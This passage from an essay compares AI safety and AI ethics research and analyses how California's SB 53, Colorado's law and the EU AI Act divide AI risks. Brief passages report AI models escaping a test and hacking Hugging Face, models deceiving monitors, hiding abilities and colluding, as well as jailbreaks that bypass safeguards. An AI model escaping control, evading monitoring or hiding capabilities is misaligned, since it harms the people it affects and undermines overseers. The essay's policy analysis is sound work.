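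Suppose, for illustration, that a society can absorb a shock of size 100. Each year AI reduces this capacity by 8 points and repairs restore 5, for a net loss of 3. After 13 years the capacity is 61, so the society would survive a shock of size 60. A year later it is 58, and the same shock would destroy the society. If the early harms also damage the institutions that do the repairs, so that they restore only 3 points a year, the society becomes vulnerable to that shock after nine years instead of 14.

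On this view, work on disinformation or biased policing also reduces existential risk, so the two fields have less reason to compete. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the related argument that humans could lose control without any AI system seizing it, because governments and companies that no longer need human workers would have less reason to look after people.

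The argument depends on repairs being slower than the damage. In the example, if repairs restored 8 points a year, no damage would accumulate. Societies have often adapted to new technologies by passing laws, changing habits and inventing defences, and AI may help with the repairs. Nobody has a good way to measure a society's capacity to absorb shocks, so it is hard to say whether that capacity is falling.

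Step five is also a big step, because the risk is existential only if AI makes recovery impossible. Europe recovered from the plague of the fourteenth century, which killed perhaps a third or more of its people. Kasirzadeh explains why a collapse might happen much better than she explains why it would be permanent. Even without this step, her argument still supports worrying about catastrophe.

People in either field might object to Kasirzadeh's theory. If every harm could contribute to the end of civilisation, calling a risk "existential" no longer helps anybody set priorities. A funder who adopted the theory might also rank a wrongful arrest by how much it contributed to collapse, though Kasirzadeh doesn't suggest this.

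### Sociotechnical safety

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, argued in a July 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, that making AI safe requires attention to the people and institutions that build and use it. They also argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks matter or whose values a system should follow.

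A perfectly aligned system that does exactly what its owner wants isn't safe for dissidents if its owner is a government looking for them. Better alignment would put them in more danger, because a less obedient system might make some mistakes in their favour. So safety also depends on who has the system, what they want and who can stop them. Lazar and Nelson's approach allows for the possibility, often missed in a purely technical approach, that the safest choice is not to build some systems.

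Technical researchers can reply that good institutions aren't enough either. A democratic assembly could choose admirable goals for a system that then pursues different ones, and public consultation won't reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities. This is a good objection to replacing technical work, but Lazar and Nelson don't propose doing that.

Sociotechnical safety may also be too vague an idea to change what anybody does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left it out of their comparison partly because they found it unclear what the term meant in practice and how it differed from ordinary safety research. They also suspect that calls for a sociotechnical approach have led safety researchers to mention ethical concerns without doing much about them. A safety team that took the idea seriously might invite speakers of African American English to help decide what its filter should block, and then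 change the filter accordingly.

### An association and five projects

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a nonprofit whose founders include Stuart Russell. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, a few days before the summit at which Vance dismissed AI safety, and another in 2026. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* was written for this audience and calls for shared research programmes and venues. It is reasonable to hope that these efforts will bring the fields together, but the people who attend the conferences probably need the least persuading, and it is too early to know whether attending changes how they work.

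Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest starting with problems that neither field can solve well alone. They found five opportunities in the papers that engage with both fields or combine their concerns. The counts below are rough because they come from a language model's unchecked coding.

- **What tests can prove.** About three-quarters of the papers from each field discussed what evidence a claim about safety needs. The two groups could agree on what a benchmark score does and doesn't establish, and stop discovering the same faults separately.
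- **How safeguards interact.** Researchers could test systematically whether a measure that serves one goal damages another, and record who bears the harm.
- **Open models.** Safety researchers know more about misuse, and ethics researchers have thought more about who can afford access. A release plan needs both.
- **Groups of AI systems.** Agents that are safe separately may collude, or all fail at once because they share a component. If a hundred employers rent the same hiring model, for instance, one flaw could shut the same applicant out of all of them. Only six papers dealt with this subject.
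- **Public oversight and competition.** Papers from both fields largely agree that racing encourages developers to neglect precautions. Yet 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridged the fields discussed public oversight, compared with only one of the 21 ethics papers, although accountability is one of the main subjects of AI ethics.

The project on safeguards looks the most promising because its question is clear, both fields already have the methods, and a developer could act on the answer before the next release. The project on competition is probably the hardest, because companies and governments can agree with all the research and still keep competing.

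Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also ask whether joint doctoral programmes, mixed red teams or shared standards for peer review would help. A mixed red team seems the easiest to try. A virologist and a speaker of the dialect that the filter misreads could test the same model in the same week.

### Reasons to stay apart

Merging the fields could dilute the aims of both. If a single body gave each model one overall mark, a model that scored 98 out of 100 for fairness and 40 for resistance to misuse would average 69. It might pass even though it helps people make weapons. A high security score could also hide serious discrimination. Campaigners have a similar worry about compromise. A group that wants to ban police face recognition may have to settle for a call for "appropriate oversight" if it needs the agreement of people with other priorities.

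The fields may also catch more mistakes by working differently. If two reviewers each independently miss 20 per cent of a system's faults, together they will miss only 4 per cent. If they have the same training and use the same tests, they may both miss the same 20 per cent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept this argument for keeping separate lines of research. They advocate joining particular problems, but leave open whether joining the communities or their philosophies is possible or desirable.

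People in AI ethics have most reason to object that one field can adopt the other's language without changing its own work. A company might add the word "fairness" to its safety policy without naming any result that would delay a launch. Silva and Oduro warn that even research that names anti-Black racism may fail to address it adequately or improve Black people's lives. In the other direction, an ethics researcher might call her study of stereotypes "alignment" because grants are available for alignment work. This may do no harm if the study is good, but it would make the fields look closer than they are.

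## How laws and public bodies divide the risks

A company can call its products safe, ethical or responsible without defining any of those words. Legislators have to be more exact, because a court needs to know which harm triggers a duty, who has the duty and what happens if they ignore it. Their definitions leave out many harms, and the laws don't always last. In 2026 Colorado repealed a law against discriminatory software before it had taken effect, and the European Union postponed many of its rules on such software. Meanwhile, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have joined California in passing laws on the most powerful models.

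The table compares California's SB 53, Colorado's SB 26-189 and the EU's AI Act, which has separate rules for sensitive uses of AI and for the most capable models. The thresholds are measured in arithmetic operations used to train a model. The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must act | What they must produce | Highest penalty | State in December 2026 |
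|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | The developer; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | A public safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Software that materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan, education, insurance, health care or public benefits | Whoever supplies the software and whoever uses it | Documentation, notices, and an explanation and human review after a bad outcome | $20,000 per violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; a court order may delay enforcement |
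| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A listed use, such as sorting job applications | Mainly the supplier, with lighter duties for users | Risk management, checks for bias, logs, human oversight | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | A general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | The supplier | Model tests, risk assessments, incident reports, cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

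For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.01 per cent of that revenue, while the EU's is 3 per cent. Colorado's maximum per violation is small, but its consumer law counts each affected consumer separately. If Larkfield, the invented delivery company, sent no explanation to any of the 152 people its agent rejected, the theoretical maximum would be about $3 million.

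### California's definition of a catastrophe

SB 53 applies to a narrow set of disasters. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI legislation, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

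- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition would not cover a biased hospital program that shortened thousands of lives over ten years, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and the program would not have built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped. It also excludes most of the slow, accumulating damage that Kasirzadeh thinks could lead to collapse.

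Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. The state doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the law mainly lets the attorney general enforce the thresholds companies set for themselves. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

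*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach. Developers have much of the expertise, and governments don't yet know which rules would work, so the law makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. There was a good case for compulsory disclosure, because leading developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, the year before SB 53 took effect (Stanford HAI, *Responsible AI*, 2026). Developers also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

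Under a narrow definition, officials also may not hear about near misses. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 didn't cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now calls its narrowness a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked the state to toughen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

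The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI denied the first allegation, in February. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the second allegation, which is that the company promised to publish risk assessments covering loss of control and didn't do so. An outsider could notice this only because the promise was public, which is a point in the law's favour.

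California regulates AI safety risks and workplace harms from AI in separate laws. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for third-party assessments of AI safety risks. The press release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it the first in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia. Newsom also signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people.

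### What Colorado removed

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, was the most ambitious American attempt to write the concerns of AI ethics into law. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and it would have required users to assess the systems' impact every year. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about it from the start. Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 and only delayed the starting date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

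Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court. The US Justice Department joined the case (Illinois Lawyer Now, *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists*, 2026), and in April the court paused enforcement. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026) and the requirement for annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

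The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, gives rights to individuals instead. If Larkfield's agent rejects an applicant in Denver, Larkfield must explain the decision and the software's part in it to her within 30 days. If she asks, Larkfield must also tell her which version of the software it used and let her correct factual errors, such as a missing forklift licence, but she can't demand a correction of her score. She can ask for a review by a trained person who looks at the original evidence, can overturn the decision and doesn't simply accept the software's recommendation. This is a better safeguard than a manager who approves every list, although Larkfield only has to offer it where that is "commercially reasonable".

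But nobody at Larkfield has to calculate the selection rates that worried its ethics reviewer. The applicant would learn from her letter why the agent rejected her, but not whether it rejected people like her more often. Detecting that requires comparing groups, as the founding studies in AI ethics did.

Colorado's older discrimination laws still apply, and the new statute makes them somewhat easier to use. Suppliers and users must keep records for three years, courts must divide liability between them according to fault, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. These provisions would help with some of the problems in *Mobley v. Workday*, where the applicants have struggled to get records.

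Enforcement of the new duties may be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature expects the work to take four-tenths of one employee's time and provided $46,190 for the first year. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a letter with October's draft rules promises to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". He objects that the promise isn't binding and wants at least a year's delay. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups also asked for more time.

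According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the court's pause on the Colorado AI Act also covers its replacement, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the deadline for that request as 11 June, whereas LawFuel puts it at 28 days after the state completes its rules.

### The EU's two timetables

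The EU's rules on high-risk uses are the closest to those Colorado gave up. These uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A supplier must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, while public bodies, lenders and some insurers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The duties depend on how a system is used, so a small firm with a crude scoring program has the same basic duties as Google.

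These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. The official reason for the delay is that companies need technical standards that aren't ready.

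Although the Omnibus weakened the Act in some ways, it kept the basic approach, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's regulator, confirms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus bans some further practices and extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The wider legal basis is useful because a company can't easily compare its treatment of ethnic groups if privacy law stops it from recording ethnicity. Some rules on rights were already in force. Since February 2025, for example, the Act has banned most software that infers employees' emotions at work, with fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover.

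The rules for the most capable models kept their original dates. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, but the code of practice that most large developers follow is narrower. Its first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final version leaves discrimination off the list of four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider whether a model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

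The laws on catastrophe went ahead while those on discrimination shrank or stalled. The number of companies affected seems to explain this better than the distraction argument does. SB 53 imposes its main duties on perhaps a dozen rich developers, most of which had already published frameworks. Colorado's first law would have applied to employers, banks, landlords, schools and hospitals across the state, which had far more reason to lobby against it. The federal government also opposed Colorado's law because it disliked rules on discrimination, not because it was worried about extinction.

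### One company under all three laws

Suppose the developer of Larkfield's underlying model starts selling its own hiring agent in California, Colorado and the EU. The table shows how similar jobs recur.

| Job | Catastrophic and systemic risk | Decisions about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | Californian framework; EU systemic-risk assessment | EU risk management from December 2027; Colorado requires none |
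| Describe the product | Public report in California; technical file for the EU's AI Office | Instructions for employers in both Colorado and the EU |
| Report problems | California's emergency office, usually within 15 days; the EU's AI Office | Rejected applicants in Colorado, within 30 days; national regulators in the EU from December 2027 |
| Keep records | Unredacted Californian documents for five years | Three years in Colorado; ten years for EU technical documents |

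The developer can avoid some of this repetition. A single framework could probably satisfy California and the EU on catastrophic risk, and one set of instructions could serve employers in Denver and Berlin. But the thresholds differ, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations comes under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under SB 53. SB 53 lets California accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reports, but it has no such provision for European reports.

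The company will also have to examine the same agent separately for each kind of harm. If the agent favours applicants who answer messages within minutes, that belongs in the file the EU requires for high-risk systems, not in an SB 53 report. If the model underneath it deceives the company's monitors, California's emergency office may learn of it, but the applicant in Denver won't. The laws therefore encourage companies to keep separate teams for the two kinds of harm, as Microsoft largely does already.

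California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, deals with both kinds of risk because he enforces SB 53 as well as civil-rights and consumer law. In February, The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that his office was adding in-house expertise on AI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report that he is investigating the incident SB 53 missed and watching whether AI companies obey state laws, including those on privacy, competition and civil rights.

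### Four summits and two new names

Governments have changed their vocabulary faster than their laws. Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 the AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration there that focused on frontier models but also mentioned fairness, privacy and bias. In Seoul in May 2024, governments promised AI that was "safe, innovative and inclusive". France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India organised its programme around people, planet and progress, and one of its seven working groups covered "safe and trusted AI".

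The change became a dispute at the Paris summit. *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* quotes Vance telling the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and in it Ng hoped that the meeting would speed up development. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government wanted more attention to some dangers, complaining that the statement didn't deal adequately with national security or explain how global governance would work. Vance, by contrast, warned against excessive regulation.

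Three days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, nevertheless said that its work wouldn't change. This was probably true for most of the staff, since the institute had always tested whether models could help with weapons and hacking, and it went on to fund alignment research. It also gained a team on criminal misuse. But in early 2024 the institute had also reported that image generators produced racially biased pictures, and the new remit left little room for such work.

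The American institute belonged to the standards agency NIST. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's outside partners, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it sought and giving priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

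CAISI kept much of the old institute's technical work. It still tests models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and developers still take part voluntarily. It now also compares American models with foreign competitors. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's claims, which is a form of bias testing but does not cover discrimination in areas such as hiring.

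In both countries, officials removed "safety" from the institutes' names and kept most of the safety tests, but dropped discrimination from the institutes' work. Silva and Oduro argue that developers, government institutes and research nonprofits now decide which risks anyone measures. This seems right about the institutes, but the renaming doesn't fit the theory that the AI safety field captured them. Vance and Lutnick disliked talk of safety too, and kept the tests they could justify as national security.

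### When correcting bias counts as deception

American federal policy now actively opposes some measures against bias. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later closed its disparate-impact investigations. That July he ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, he singled out Colorado's, which he said might force models to produce false results.

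The Federal Trade Commission turned that complaint into a legal theory in July 2026. It warned in a proposed policy statement that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The proposal names Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

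The theory could make sense in some cases. Customers could fairly complain if a firm secretly raised some applicants' scores and sold them as pure predictions of performance. But the theory assumes that the original output was accurate. Correcting the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied made its scores reflect more accurately who was ill. A company that wants to make such a correction now has to wonder whether a federal agency will call it deception, even though the new Colorado law doesn't require the correction.

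### UNESCO and the International AI Safety Report

International bodies have divided the subject similarly. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 countries adopted in November 2021, begins with human rights and dignity. Its ten principles include fairness, privacy, human oversight, and safety and security, and it has chapters on gender, culture, work and the environment. It says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should make the final decision when a choice is irreversible or concerns life and death. This last rule guides the people in charge of a system but gives little help if the system resists their control.

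UNESCO's Recommendation isn't binding. UNESCO offers countries a method for assessing how ready they are to apply it and a template for ethical impact assessments, but can't fine a government that ignores both. The United States was not a UNESCO member when the Recommendation was adopted in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no recommendations. It reviews evidence, and it sorts risks by how they arise:

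- Malicious use covers crime and other harm with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions are unreliable behaviour and loss of control.
- Systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, such as doctors losing skills they no longer practise.

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" differently from EU law. A model that helps to make a nerve agent is a systemic risk under the AI Act, but they would classify it under malicious use.

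Critics say that the report neglects bias, and they are largely right. The 2025 edition had sections on reliability, bias and loss of control under the heading of malfunctions. The 2026 edition kept the heading and the other two sections but removed the one on bias. It still mentions discrimination in passing, for instance when comparing developers' safety frameworks. It also notes that sexual deepfakes disproportionately target women and girls, but that harm comes from malicious users. The report does not review whether models treat people unequally in ordinary use.

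Leaving some subjects to other bodies is fair, but UNESCO's document is a five-year-old set of principles with no annual review of new evidence. Officials who read only the *International AI Safety Report* would learn a lot about whether models can help make weapons, but little about whether a model can fairly choose who gets an interview.

### Extinction in a consumer case

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

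The plaintiffs sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which is best known for cases about misleading prices, because they had few alternatives. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and that law doesn't prohibit building a dangerous model. The Unfair Competition Law is much broader. It bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a court can order a company to stop.

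The plaintiffs' first difficulty is that a private party can sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice, and extinction is a possible future harm that has not yet caused any such loss. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer because the association had diverted staff time to deal with the insurer's policy. Public Citizen could try a similar argument, but the companies will probably answer that campaigning is part of its normal work.

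The court would also have to decide what makes the practice unfair. Under one test, Californian courts weigh the harm to consumers against the usefulness of the company's conduct. This resembles the expected-loss argument, so a judge might have to compare a small chance of eight billion deaths with the benefits of better medicine and software. Judges are used to deciding whether a label misled shoppers, but they have no established way to estimate the probability of human extinction.

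The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered catastrophic risk and chose, in SB 53, to require disclosure instead of a halt. Courts don't let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law against conduct that another law clearly permits. But SB 53 doesn't declare frontier AI development lawful, and it states that its duties add to those under other laws.

The leaders' warnings are probably the most awkward evidence for the defence. Leaders of most of the defendants signed the extinction statement or the pause letter. If their companies now argue that the danger is remote, the plaintiffs can ask why those leaders told the public otherwise. If the companies argue that the danger is real but they are managing it responsibly, they will have to show the court how. Meta is in a more comfortable position because its leaders didn't sign the extinction statement.
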